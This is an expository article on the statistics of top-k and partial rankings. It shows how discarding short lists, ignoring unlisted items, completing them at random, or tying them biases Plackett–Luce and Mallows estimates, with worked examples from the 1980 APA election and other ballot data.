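# Learning from top-k rankings: the bias from discarding partial rankings, and how to avoid it

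## Top-k rankings and the models fitted to them

A ranking is an ordering of a set of items from best to worst. Voters produce rankings when they list candidates in order of preference, and shoppers do when they tell a market researcher which features of a car matter most to them. Statisticians fit probability models to rankings to describe what a population prefers, to find groups of like-minded people in it, or to predict how someone would order items they have not yet compared. There are n! ways to order n items (n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), which is 24 for four items, 120 for five and about 87 billion for fourteen. Few people will rank fourteen candidates, and many will not rank even five, so they list only their first few choices.

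An analyst who discards the short lists keeps only the people who ranked everything, whose preferences may differ from everyone else's. Treating a short list as if it were complete adds information that nobody gave. Either practice can distort estimates of what people prefer. The methods that avoid both all require stating exactly what a short list means.

### What a short list means

Take four items, A, B, C and D. A *full ranking* puts all four in order, for instance A, B, C, D. A *top-k ranking* is an ordered list of a person's k best items, where every unlisted item comes below the listed ones in an unknown order. Someone who hands in the top-1 list "A" could have any of six full rankings in mind:

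- A, B, C, D
- A, B, D, C
- A, C, B, D
- A, C, D, B
- A, D, B, C
- A, D, C, B

These six are the *completions* of the list, the full rankings that agree with it. A top-k list from n items has (n − k)! completions, so the top-2 list "A, B" has two and the top-3 list "A, B, C" has one. A list that names all but one item therefore determines the full ranking. *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data* (2026) uses the same convention for lists of varying length, with the full ranking as the special case k = n.

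A *subset ranking* orders some of the items and leaves open where the others stand. It can look the same as a top-k list but contain much less information. Suppose there are four items, A, B, C and D, and someone who has tried only A and B prefers A. Their answer "A, B" settles one of the six pairs. Twelve of the 24 full rankings agree with it, including D, C, A, B, where A and B come last. As a top-2 list, "A, B" settles five of the six pairs, because A beats B and both beat C and D, and leaves open only the order of C and D.

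The difference between top-k lists and subset rankings comes from the question people were answering, and a data file may not show which kind it contains. "Name your two favourites" produces top-2 lists, and "which of these two do you prefer?" produces subset rankings. The field's terms don't reliably distinguish them either. Huang, Kapoor and Guestrin (2014), in *Riffled Independence for Efficient Inference with Partial Rankings*, count top-k lists among "partial" rankings and call subset rankings "incomplete". Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, use "incomplete" for any ranking with items missing, including top-k lists.

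### The 1980 psychologists' election

Papers on this topic often use ballots from the 1980 presidential election of the American Psychological Association (APA). Members could rank up to five candidates: William Bevan, Ira Iscoe, Charles Kiesler, Max Siegle and Logan Wright. Mollica and Tardella (2015), in *Bayesian Plackett-Luce Mixture Models for Partially Ranked Data*, analyse all 15,449 ballots and report first choices separately for each number of candidates ranked.

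| Candidates named | Ballots | Share of ballots | Completions per ballot | Kiesler first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5,141 | 33.3% | 24 | 23.3% |
| Two | 2,462 | 15.9% | 6 | 31.9% |
| Three | 2,108 | 13.6% | 2 | 20.1% |
| Four or five (full) | 5,738 | 37.1% | 1 | 28.0% |
| All ballots | 15,449 | 100% | | 26.0% |

For example, 1,198 members named only Kiesler, 302 listed Bevan and then Kiesler, and 186 gave the full order Kiesler, Bevan, Iscoe, Wright, Siegle.

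Full rankings are the most common type of ballot but well short of a majority. Some papers give different figures. Huang and colleagues write in a figure caption that most of the electorate gave full rankings, although they correctly write in the introduction that most voters ranked only their top few candidates. Nakamura, Yano and Komaki (2019), in *Learning Partially Ranked Data Based on Graph Regularization*, swap the counts for full and one-name ballots and give the total as 15,549. The documentation in the R package ConsRank, *American Psychological Association dataset, full version*, matches Mollica and Tardella's figures of 15,449 ballots, 5,738 of them complete.

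The last column of the table shows that Kiesler's share of first places is nearly twelve points higher on two-name ballots than on three-name ballots. With more than 2,000 ballots in each group, that gap is far too wide to be due to chance. His share does not change steadily with list length, so we can't conclude that his supporters simply wrote shorter lists, but members who wrote lists of different lengths plainly had different preferences. Some studies still use only the full rankings. *Uncovering the Riffled Independence Structure of Rankings* (2010) describes the dataset as a collection of 5,738 ballots, which leaves out the other 9,711.

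### Two models of full rankings

*An autocomplete model for elections* (2026) lists many studies that fit the Plackett–Luce and Mallows models to rankings, several of them using data from the 1980 election. Both models give a probability to every full ranking, but in quite different ways.

The *Plackett–Luce model*, which goes back to work by Luce in 1959 and Plackett in 1975, builds a ranking from the top. Every item i has a positive weight w. The person picks a first item with probability proportional to its weight, sets it aside, picks the next from those left in the same way, and carries on until nothing remains. The probability of the ranking x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is the product of the probabilities of these choices:

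$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{w_{x_t}}{w_{x_t} + w_{x_{t+1}} + \cdots + w_{x_n}}$$

Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues use a three-item example with weights of 14 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C. The ranking A, B, C has probability 14/20 × 5/6 × 1, or 0.583. The reverse order has probability 1/20 × 5/19 × 1, or 0.013. Only the ratios between weights matter, so multiplying all three by ten does not change any probability. The most probable ranking always lists the items from the highest weight to the lowest. The probability that A ranks above B is 14/19, whatever the weight of C.

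The model also extends easily to top-k lists. The product stops after k factors, and the denominators still include the unlisted items. The top-1 list "A" has probability 14/20, or 0.7, which is the sum of the probabilities of the two full rankings that start with A (0.583 + 0.117).

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) classifies Plackett–Luce as a latent-utility model. In such a model, each person has a score for every item, consisting of a fixed part plus random noise, and ranks the items by score. If the fixed part is the logarithm of the item's weight and the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the rankings follow Plackett–Luce exactly.

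The *Mallows model*, from 1957, starts from a central ranking σ and makes other rankings less probable the further they lie from it. The usual measure is the Kendall distance d(π, σ), the number of pairs that the rankings π and σ put in opposite orders. It equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. The formula, in the notation of Nakamura and colleagues, is

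$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-c\,d(\pi,\sigma)}}{Z(c)}$$

where c is a positive number that sets how tightly rankings cluster around the centre, and Z(c) is the sum of the numerators over all n! rankings, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If the central ranking is A, B, C and c is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, each additional pair in the wrong order halves the probability. The numerators for the six possible rankings are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 21/8, so the central ranking has probability 8/21, or about 0.381. One way to interpret the model is to imagine a person who compares every pair of items, gets each comparison wrong with the same probability, and starts again whenever the answers contradict one another. With this value of c, the probability of getting a comparison wrong is 1/3.

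| Ranking | Plackett–Luce (weights 14, 5, 1) | Kendall distance from A, B, C | Mallows (c = ln 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.583 | 0 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 0.117 | 1 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 0.233 | 1 | 0.190 |
| B, C, A | 0.017 | 2 | 0.095 |
| C, A, B | 0.037 | 2 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 0.013 | 3 | 0.048 |

The rankings in the second and third rows are each a single swap away from A, B, C, so Mallows makes them equally probable. Under Plackett–Luce, the ranking that swaps A and B is twice as probable as the one that swaps B and C, because A outweighs B by less than three to one while B outweighs C by five to one. Plackett–Luce can express such differences because it has n − 1 free weights, whereas Mallows has one number c for the whole ranking. Neither model can describe an electorate split into camps with opposed tastes unless the analyst combines several copies into a mixture.

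### Likelihood, bias and consistency

The *likelihood* of a set of parameter values is the probability that the model gives to the observed data under those values. *Maximum likelihood* estimation picks the values that make it largest. Suppose 100 people hand in top-1 lists, and 70 name A, 25 name B and 5 name C. With Plackett–Luce weights scaled to add up to 1, the likelihood is the weight of A to the power 70, times the weight of B to the power 25, times the weight of C to the power 5. It is largest when the weights equal the shares of people who named each item, 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, which is the ratio 14 : 5 : 1 again. With longer lists, the weights usually can't be read directly from the shares, and a computer has to search for them.

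An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate. Its *bias* is the difference between its average estimate over repeated samples and the true value. An estimator is *consistent* if its estimates converge to the true value as the data grow. Many good estimators have a small bias that approaches zero with more data, and this seldom matters in a large survey. A bias that persists is much worse, because more data then makes the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate.

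A three-item example from Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues shows how misreading a list can produce this kind of lasting bias. Full rankings follow Plackett–Luce with weights 14, 5 and 1 for items A, B and C. Everyone reports their top two items, which is enough to determine the full ranking, but the analyst mistakes the lists for subset rankings. The true probability that B ranks above C is 5/6, or 0.833. However, B and C appear together only on the lists of people who put A last, about 3% of the total, and on those lists B ranks above C with probability 19/34, or 0.559. Collecting more lists would only estimate 0.559 more precisely.

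In the misread data, A still beats B and C more often than not (0.714 and 0.760), and B still beats C, so the analyst would get the order of the items right but the strength of the preferences wrong. For some purposes, the order is enough. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues therefore treat recovering the order as a separate goal, weaker than estimating the weights, and an estimator can be consistent for the order without being consistent for the weights.

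### From a full ranking to a reported list

The example above already relied on a two-step picture that underlies most work on top-k data. Each person's full ranking π is a random draw from a preference model, such as Plackett–Luce or Mallows, with probability P(π). A *censoring process* then determines how many items the person reports, and it produces a list of length k with probability P(k | π), which may depend on the ranking. Nakamura and colleagues multiply the two to get the joint probability of a full ranking and a list length. The analyst sees only the reported list τ, so its probability is a sum over its completions, written here as C(τ):

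$$P(\tau) = \sum_{\pi \in C(\tau)} P(k \mid \pi)\,P(\pi)$$

Suppose the weights are again 14, 5 and 1, and 40% of people stop after one name whatever their ranking. The top-1 list "A" then has probability 0.4 × 0.583 + 0.4 × 0.117 = 0.28, which is 0.4 times its Plackett–Luce probability of 0.7. If instead people with the ranking A, C, B stop after one name 80% of the time, and everyone else 40%, the probability becomes 0.4 × 0.583 + 0.8 × 0.117, or about 0.327, and no common stopping rate factors out of the sum. Part of A's apparent support on the one-name lists then comes from people with the ranking A, C, B stopping early more often.

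Learning from incomplete rankings requires some assumption about the censoring process. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues imagine a process that leaves a ranking intact when a certain item comes last and deletes that item otherwise. The item would then come last in every ranking that includes it, even if most people ranked it highly, and no amount of data would reveal the error.

The picture also assumes that each person has a full ranking in mind. Huang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and set aside cases where people have not seen all the items. *Time Series Analysis of Rankings* (2025) reports that assuming a hidden full ranking is the most common way to deal with missing ranks in Mallows-type models. The assumption is convenient but often doubtful. A psychologist who voted for Kiesler alone in 1980 may have had settled views on the other four candidates, or may barely have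 known who they were. In the second case, the 24 completions of the ballot are at best answers the voter might have given if pressed to rank the others.

How much this matters depends on the model. The Plackett–Luce probability of a top-k list depends only on the choices a person made and the items still available at each choice, so the order of the unlisted items doesn't affect it. The Kendall distance in the Mallows model compares full rankings, so an analyst has to sum the probabilities of all full rankings consistent with the list. Both models require the unlisted items to rank below the listed ones. If a voter left out a candidate they didn't know well but would have liked if they had, their list is closer to a subset ranking.

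## What happens when partial rankings are discarded

For decades, researchers have studied the 1980 psychologists' election using only its 5,738 full ballots. Diaconis (1989), in *A Generalization of Spectral Analysis with Application to Ranked Data*, used them to illustrate a general method for splitting data into simpler patterns. *Sparse Choice Models* (2010) treats their distribution as the "true" one that its method should recover, though it notes that members cast more than 15,000 ballots. *Uncovering and Displaying the Coherent Groups of Rank Data* (2021) also keeps only the full ballots. It finds two pairs of similar candidates, the research psychologists and the clinical psychologists, which confirms an earlier analysis. That agreement is weak evidence about the electorate as a whole if both analyses leave out the same voters.

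Huang, Kapoor and Guestrin (2011), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference with Partial Ranking Queries*, write that discarding partial rankings is common because such rankings have a reputation for being hard to fit. Fitting them is indeed hard when there are many items. A list that names only one of 14 candidates can be completed in more than six billion ways. For about 5,000 lists from an election of that size, they estimate that working through the completions one by one would take a century, while their own shortcut took ten seconds.

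### The selection formula

Write r(π) for the probability that a person whose full ranking is π reports all of it. A randomly chosen person then holds the ranking π and reports it in full with probability r(π)P(π). Adding this up over all n! rankings gives R, the share of people who hand in full rankings. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the distribution that a full-only analysis works with:

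$$P(\pi \mid \text{full}) = \frac{r(\pi)\,P(\pi)}{R}, \qquad R = \sum_{\pi'} r(\pi')\,P(\pi')$$

If r(π) is the same for every ranking, it equals R and cancels, and the full rankings are a smaller random sample of the population. Otherwise, each ranking's share is multiplied by r(π)/R, so people who complete their ballots more often than average are over-represented.

Because r(π) is a probability, the factor must be between zero and 1/R. In the 1980 election R was 0.371, so a ranking's share of the full ballots could in principle be anywhere from zero to 2.7 times its share of the electorate. If 95% of people report in full, no ranking can be over-represented by more than about 5%.

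### Lost precision and bias

Discarding short lists always reduces precision. If the 15,449 ballots are a random sample from a larger population of psychologists, Kiesler's share of first choices has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.35 percentage points with all the ballots and 0.59 points with only the full ones. Estimates of second-choice shares lose less precision, because 5,141 of the discarded ballots don't list a second choice. An analyst can make up for the lost precision by collecting more ballots.

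Bias arises only when r(π) varies between rankings, and collecting more ballots doesn't reduce it. Every ballot in the 1980 election contains a first choice, so the bias in first choices can be measured. The table uses the shares that Mollica and Tardella report.

| Candidate | First choices, all ballots | First choices, full ballots | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiesler | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 |
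| Siegle | 21.0% | 20.4% | −0.6 |
| Wright | 19.4% | 19.7% | +0.3 |
| Bevan | 18.8% | 18.4% | −0.4 |
| Iscoe | 14.8% | 13.5% | −1.3 |

An analysis of only the full ballots ranks the candidates in the right order but overstates Kiesler's lead over Siegle, at 7.6 points instead of 5.0. Its 95% confidence interval for Kiesler's share, 26.8% to 29.2%, excludes the share among all ballots. These errors are modest and would not matter for many purposes, but they concern only first choices. Nobody can run the same check on fourth choices, because it would require the answers of the people who left them out.

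### An electorate whose favourite loses its lead

The bias can be much larger than this. Suppose 1,000 voters rank A, B and C according to a Plackett–Luce model with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Of those who put A first, 80% name only A, perhaps because they care little about the other two. Of those who put B or C first, 20% name only their favourite. The table shows the expected numbers, rounded to whole voters.

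| Full ranking | Voters who hold it | Report it in full | Name only their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| A, C, B | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| B, A, C | 214 | 171 | 43 |
| B, C, A | 86 | 69 | 17 |
| C, A, B | 125 | 100 | 25 |
| C, B, A | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The full ballots rank A first 100 times, B 240 times and C 160 times. The selection formula gives the same result. Half of all voters report in full, so A's share of first places on the full ballots is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.5, or 20%, compared with its true share of 50%. Fitting Plackett–Luce to the full ballots alone gives weights of about 0.33 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.25 for C, so B leads instead of A. The head-to-head result also flips, since A ranks above B for 62.5% of all voters but on only 40% of the full ballots.

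The fitted weight of A is higher than 20% because the model also learns from second choices, which are accurate here. Whether a voter stops early depends only on their first choice, so among voters with the same favourite, second choices on the full ballots still follow the true weights. For instance, 171 of the 240 full ballots that start with B put A above C, which matches the true ratio of 5 to 2. The estimate is a compromise between the distorted first choices and the accurate second choices, so it can be wrong even where the full ballots match the electorate. B ranks above C on 60% of the full ballots, as in the electorate, but the fitted weights imply 62%.

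With a million voters, the estimates would vary less but would still center on 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25. Of the 500 discarded ballots, 400 name A, 60 name B and 40 name C. Fitting the model to all 1,000 ballots recovers the true weights, because whether a voter stops early depends only on their first choice, which every ballot includes.

The leader can change with a smaller gap in completion rates than 80% against 20%. Among the full ballots, B gets more first places than A whenever B's supporters are more than 5/3 times as likely as A's to complete their ballots, for example if 80% of B's supporters and 47% of A's do.

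A careful analyst might notice the problem in this example, because the fitted model predicts that A comes first on 165 of the 500 full ballots, but A actually comes first on 100. The difference is about six standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. Other patterns of early stopping don't produce such a discrepancy.

### Full rankings that fit the wrong model perfectly

Nakamura and colleagues construct a pattern of this kind for the Mallows model. Suppose the population's rankings have centre σ and concentration c, and each person either reports everything or names only a favourite. The probability of reporting everything depends on how far the person's ranking lies from the centre:

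$$r(\pi) = R\,\frac{Z(c)}{Z(c^*)}\,e^{-(c^*-c)\,d(\pi,\sigma)}$$

Here c* is any other concentration, and R is again the overall share of full rankings. Multiplying by the Mallows probability of π cancels both Z(c) and the terms in c:

$$r(\pi)\,P(\pi) = R\,\frac{Z(c)}{Z(c^*)}\,e^{-(c^*-c)\,d(\pi,\sigma)} \cdot \frac{e^{-c\,d(\pi,\sigma)}}{Z(c)} = R\,\frac{e^{-c^*d(\pi,\sigma)}}{Z(c^*)}$$

The selection formula divides by R to give the distribution of the full rankings, which is exactly a Mallows model with concentration c* instead of c.

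In one of the paper's simulations, there are five items, 70% of people report a full ranking, c is 1 and c* is 1.2. People who hold the central ranking report it in full 96% of the time, compared with 78% for people whose ranking is one swap away and 13% for people who hold the reverse order. The central ranking therefore makes up 27% of the full rankings, although only 20% of the population holds it. An analyst who keeps only the full rankings would find the right centre but overestimate how much people agree with one another. No test of fit could detect this error, because the full rankings do follow a Mallows model.

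The algebra is exact only when the formula for r(π) is at most 1. In another simulation, c* is 0.8 and the formula exceeds 1 for rankings four or more swaps from the centre. Nakamura and colleagues cap the probability at 1 there, so the full rankings follow a Mallows model only approximately.

Selective reporting can also move the centre. Take the three-item Mallows model from the previous section, with centre A, B, C and c = ln 2. Two-thirds of the population prefer A to B. Suppose people who prefer A to B report in full 20% of the time and people who prefer B to A do so 80% of the time, which makes R equal to 0.4. The ranking A, B, C has probability 0.381 in the population and 0.381 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.190 among the full rankings. For B, A, C the figures are 0.190 and 0.190 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 0.381. The same calculation for the other four rankings shows that the full rankings follow a Mallows model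 with the same concentration but with centre B, A, C. An analyst who fitted a Mallows model to the full rankings would therefore get a perfect fit but wrongly conclude that B is the population's favourite.

When a population consists of several camps and some are more likely than others to give full rankings, discarding partial rankings can distort the camps' apparent sizes, even though the rankings within each camp look normal. Nakamura and colleagues simulate two equally large camps with different central rankings. If 98% of one camp and 42% of the other report in full, 70% of the population does so overall, but the first camp appears to make up 70% of the population instead of half.

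Good fit is therefore weak evidence that an analysis of only the full rankings describes everyone. For the 1980 election, Mollica and Tardella fitted a mixture of seven Plackett–Luce models to the full ballots and checked whether it reproduced the observed first choices and pairwise comparisons. On their scale, a correct model should score close to 0.5, and a score below 0.05 indicates a problem. The mixture scored 0.50 and 0.51 on the two checks, even though the full ballots overstate Kiesler's support.

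### Discarding answers in a randomised experiment

Random assignment does not protect against this bias if the treatment affects what people report. *Causal Inference with Ranking Data* (Atsusaka, 2022) studies whether a candidate gains from appearing at the top of the ballot. For the 2022 mayoral election in Oakland, California, Atsusaka showed survey respondents the ten candidates in random order and asked them to rank up to three. A simple way to estimate the effect for one candidate is to drop everyone who did not rank that candidate and compare the candidate's average rank among the rest.

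Averaging a candidate's rank over only the people who ranked the candidate can make a helpful position on the list look harmful. Suppose that when a candidate's name appears lower on the list, 30 of 100 people rank the candidate, all in first place. When the name moves to the top, the same kind of people still rank the candidate first, and another 30 of 100 add the candidate in third place. The average rank worsens from 1 to 2, even though twice as many people ranked the candidate and nobody liked the candidate less. This happens because discarding the people who didn't rank the candidate leaves a different mix of voters in each case.

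In the Oakland data, ballot position seems to affect who gets ranked. Among the 169 respondents who passed the attention checks, five of the ten candidates appeared on more lists when their names were at the top, and the other five appeared on fewer. With so few respondents, some of these differences may be due to chance.

Atsusaka keeps the incomplete answers and calculates a range for each effect. A candidate missing from a three-name list must rank between fourth and tenth, so assuming the best and worst cases in each group gives the largest and smallest effects consistent with the data. The ranges for all ten candidates included zero. They are wide because the method assumes nothing about the missing ranks. Dropping the incomplete answers avoids these wide ranges but requires assuming that the people who remain are comparable.

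### How much the short lists add

Huang and colleagues ran the main experiments comparing analysis of full rankings alone with analysis of all the data. Their model splits the items into groups, ranks each group separately and then interleaves the rankings, like a riffle shuffle of cards. The group rankings and the interleaving are independent of one another. A group can split again into smaller ones, so the groups form a tree that the analyst has to learn from the data. To use short lists, Huang and colleagues apply the EM algorithm, which repeatedly estimates the missing parts from the current model and refits it.

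The model trained on 5,000 full ballots from the 1980 election produced a tree that matched the politics of the association. It grouped the research psychologists Bevan and Kiesler, grouped the clinical psychologists Siegle and Wright, and left the community psychologist Iscoe separate. Huang and colleagues then drew 300 ballots at random, of which about 100 were full. Training on only the full ballots in this sample gave a different tree, but training on all 300 gave the same tree as the 5,000 by the third round of refitting.

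This shows that partial ballots can make up for a shortage of full ones. It can't show whether full ballots mislead, because the tree used as the correct answer also came from full ballots. On the complete dataset, Huang and colleagues describe the gain from adding the partial ballots as insignificant, and attribute this to the unusually large number of full ones. One would expect little gain in precision, since 5,738 ballots are already enough to estimate a five-candidate model quite well. But the two-point error in Kiesler's share would remain however many full ballots there were.

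They also varied the minimum list length, training the model separately on all the ballots, on those with at least two names, on those with at least three, and on only the full ones. They repeated each run on 200 resampled datasets and scored the fitted model by the probability it gave to ballots not used in training. On average, the score improved as shorter lists were included, but each shorter length helped less, because a shorter list is consistent with more full rankings.

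In a test on simulated data, Huang and colleagues started with 343 full rankings and added up to 64,000 partial ones. They learned the tree once and then kept it fixed, so only the model's probabilities could improve. Predictions for 5,000 new rankings became more accurate as they added partial rankings. Full rankings are often scarce in real data too, and sometimes there are none. One dataset recorded the order in which about 300 readers opened eight news posts. No reader had opened all eight, so an analysis using only full rankings was impossible.

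The largest test on real data used more than 60,000 ballots from the Meath constituency in the 2002 Irish parliamentary election, where voters could rank 14 candidates and over half listed only three or four. Huang and colleagues trained their own model and a more flexible one by Lebanon and Mao on 5,000 and on 25,000 ballots. Both models predicted the remaining ballots better when trained on all the training ballots than on the full ones alone, so the advantage of using short lists doesn't depend on one particular model.

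All these experiments assume that how much a person reports does not depend on their ranking. If that is true, r(π) is constant, a full-only analysis has no selection bias, and any improvement from adding short lists comes from recovered precision. If the assumption fails in the real elections, some of the improvement may come from reduced bias, but the experiments cannot separate the two. Huang and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds in Ireland. Sinn Féin usually ran a single candidate, and they note that voters who put that candidate first were more likely to name nobody else. A full-only analysis of Meath would then understate the party's support, and the error could be large because so few voters there ranked all 14 candidates.

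## What happens when partial rankings are treated as full ones

An analyst who keeps the short lists must decide how to handle the items people left out. Some methods ignore those items, some put them in a random order, and some give them all the same rank. Each approach lets the analyst use a method for full rankings, but can bias the results.

### Ignoring the unlisted items

In the first section's example, items A, B and C have Plackett–Luce weights of 14, 5 and 1, and everyone reports their top two items. The analyst mistakes these lists for subset rankings and compares two items using only the lists that name both. The exact fractions that Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues derive are easiest to follow with 1,140 voters.

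| Comparison | Lists in this order | Lists in the reverse order | Share on these lists | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 665 | 266 | 665/931 = 0.714 | 840/1,140 = 0.737 |
| A above C | 133 | 42 | 133/175 = 0.760 | 1,064/1,140 = 0.933 |
| B above C | 19 | 15 | 19/34 = 0.559 | 950/1,140 = 0.833 |

The same lists give the true shares if each unlisted item is counted as ranked below the listed ones. The 665 voters who wrote "A, B" and the 266 who wrote "B, A" all left out C, so they prefer B to C. With the 19 who wrote "B, C", 950 of the 1,140 voters prefer B to C. An analyst who ignores unlisted items compares B and C using only the 34 voters who listed both.

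A short formula shows how large the distortion is. Let S be the total weight of all the items. Under Plackett–Luce, the list "i, j" has probability w_i/S × w_j/(S − w_i). Dividing this by the probability of the list "j, i" gives the odds that i comes first when both are listed:

$$\frac{P(i, j)}{P(j, i)} = \frac{w_i w_j / (S - w_i)}{w_j w_i / (S - w_j)} = \frac{S - w_j}{S - w_i}$$

The true odds are w_i/w_j, or 5 to 1 for B against C, but the formula gives 19 to 15. A Plackett–Luce model with weights of 1/6, 1/15 and 1/19 would produce exactly the odds in the misread data. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are 0.583, 0.233 and 0.184, whereas the true ones are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The analyst would overestimate C's weight almost fourfold and couldn't detect the error by comparing the fitted win rates with the observed ones, because they match perfectly.

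The formula holds for top-2 lists from any number of items, and the distortion is worse when there are many items. Suppose the strongest of 14 candidates has 20% of the total weight and the weakest has 1%. Then 95% of voters rank the strongest above the weakest, but the strongest comes first on only 55% of the top-2 lists that name both.

In these examples, the stronger item still wins each comparison. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that this always happens under Plackett–Luce when the analyst sees only the items in two particular positions, such as first and second. In other populations, the item that most voters prefer can lose. Suppose 70% of voters hold the ranking A, C, B, 20% hold B, A, C and 10% hold A, B, C. Then 80% prefer A to B, but among top-2 lists that name both, B comes first twice as often as A.

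Even under Plackett–Luce, an analyst can get the overall order wrong by combining the comparisons incorrectly. Migali, Genalti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings*, simulated people who ordered their three best and three worst of 15 items. The algorithms were given the order within each group of three, but not the fact that the best three beat the worst three. Three standard methods, including a Plackett–Luce fit to the pairs, failed to find the correct order. An algorithm that used only which item in each pair won more often, not by how much, found it. The simulation doesn't cover ordinary top-k lists, but it shows that correct pairwise majorities don't guarantee a correct overall ranking.

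Under this misreading, a list with only one name has no effect on the fit, because the probability of ranking A first among A alone is w/w = 1 whatever A's weight w. In the previous section's example of 1,000 voters, half of whom name only a favourite, the estimates would be the same as if the analyst had discarded those ballots, and B would again appear to lead. In the 1980 psychologists' election, a third of the ballots would have no effect.

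Longer lists also lose most of their information when the unlisted items are ignored. A list of k items out of n gives the order of k(k − 1)/2 pairs among the listed items and k(n − k) pairs between a listed and an unlisted item. An Irish voter who ranked three of Meath's 14 candidates ordered 3 + 33 = 36 pairs, and ignoring the unlisted candidates keeps only the three pairs among the listed ones.

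### Putting the unlisted items in a random order

An analyst can turn each partial ranking into a full one by ordering the unlisted items at random, or by splitting its weight equally among all the full rankings consistent with it. Both methods preserve the information that listed items beat unlisted ones, but they falsely assume that people have no preferences among the items they left out.

In the 1,000-voter example, 400 people name only A. Random completion gives about 200 rankings of A, B, C and 200 of A, C, B, but 240 of these voters prefer B to C and 160 prefer C to B. After the analyst completes all 500 short ballots this way, fitting Plackett–Luce gives weights of about 0.49 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.22 for C, compared with true weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. This is much better than discarding the short ballots, which gave 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25, because the first choices are now correct.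 But the estimated weights for B and C are still too close together, and collecting more ballots would not correct this.

The error grows as lists get shorter. If all 1,000 voters named only their favourite, random completion would give weights of about 0.44, 0.30 and 0.26, even though the first choices alone are enough to recover the true weights. The error also grows with the number of items. Suppose 14 candidates are running, B has 10% of first choices, C has 2%, and everyone names only one candidate. Under Plackett–Luce, 83% of voters prefer B to C. After random completion, B ranks above C on only 54% of ballots: the 10% that name B and half of the 88% that name neither.

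In a Mallows model, random completion makes people appear to agree less than they do. In the three-item model from the first section, c is 0.69. If everyone names only a favourite and the analyst orders the other two items at random, the estimate of c converges to about 0.48.

Huang and colleagues compared random completion with their full EM algorithm on their sample of 300 ballots from the 1980 election, and the full algorithm predicted new ballots much better. Its first round divides the ballots in the same way as random completion, but each later round uses the split implied by the previous fit. In the 1,000-voter example, the first fit implies that A's supporters prefer B to C by 56 to 44, so the second round uses that split instead of 50 to 50. Further rounds approach the correct 60 to 40.

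On 2,000 ballots from Meath, the algorithm converged fastest when trained only on nearly complete rankings, and took almost 25 rounds when trained on lists of every length. Random completion amounts to stopping after the first round, so it is most tempting, and probably least accurate, when most people name only one or two items.

### Giving every unlisted item the same rank

Many summaries of rankings use average ranks or Borda counts, which award points by rank, and both need a rank for every item. A top-k list from n items leaves ranks k + 1 to n open. An analyst might give every unlisted item the first open rank, the last open rank, or the average of the open ranks, (k + 1 + n)/2. The table applies each rule to the 1,000-voter example, where one-name ballots leave ranks 2 and 3 open.

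| Rank given to unlisted items | Average rank of A | Average rank of B | Average rank of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ranks | 1.66 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| First open rank (2) | 1.63 | 1.84 | 2.03 |
| Average of open ranks (2.5) | 1.68 | 2.06 | 2.26 |
| Last rank (3) | 1.73 | 2.28 | 2.49 |

Using the last rank widens the gap between A and B from 0.36 to 0.55. It penalises B more than A because 440 of the 500 short ballots leave out B and only 100 leave out A. The true values must lie between the results for the first and last open ranks, the two extremes Atsusaka used in the Oakland study.

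The average rank does best here, but it gives the same averages as random completion, so it still moves B and C too close together. It also makes the ranks look less varied than they are, because every voter who left out C appears to have placed C at exactly 2.5. The standard deviation of C's rank falls from 0.78 to 0.69, so a standard error calculated from these ranks would be too small.

With more items, average ranks can hide large differences. If everyone names a single item out of ten, an item that a share p of people name has an average rank of 6 − 5p. An item with 30% of first choices therefore gets an average rank of 4.5, and one with 1% gets 5.95. If the other eight items have equal weights, the true average ranks of these two under Plackett–Luce are about 2.8 and 9.1. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) notes that average ranks cluster near the middle of the scale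 when everyone names a single item, and concludes that the ranking is no longer identifiable. That seems too pessimistic for large samples, because more popular items still get better average ranks.

Treating unlisted items as tied for last can also make people appear to agree much more than they do. In *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*, Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026) study consensus rankings, which minimise the number of pairs ordered differently from everyone's answers. They emphasise that a tie between unlisted items is "a consequence of the coding, not a judgement". If the consensus cannot contain ties, the coding is harmless, because a tied pair is equally far from both possible orders. If the consensus can contain ties, the coding favours tying items that few people listed.

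In one application, Romano and colleagues used responses from 12,765 Europeans who named, in order, the three sources out of seven that they would trust most to explain a disaster. They looked for the best consensus ranking with three groups of sources. When they used only the pairs that respondents had ordered, companies were alone in the bottom group. When they coded unlisted sources as tied, the bottom group contained the four sources people chose least often, which hid the particular distrust of companies.

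The effect was larger in a set of a million film ratings, where the typical user had seen only a small fraction of the films. Romano and colleagues measured agreement between the consensus and the users on a scale from −1 to 1. On the pairs of films that users had rated, it was between 0.30 and 0.42. When they tied all unrated films for last place, agreement rose to between 0.72 and 0.92, because most pairs were now tied both in the consensus and for most users. The resulting top ten for all 3,706 films was the ten films with the most ratings.

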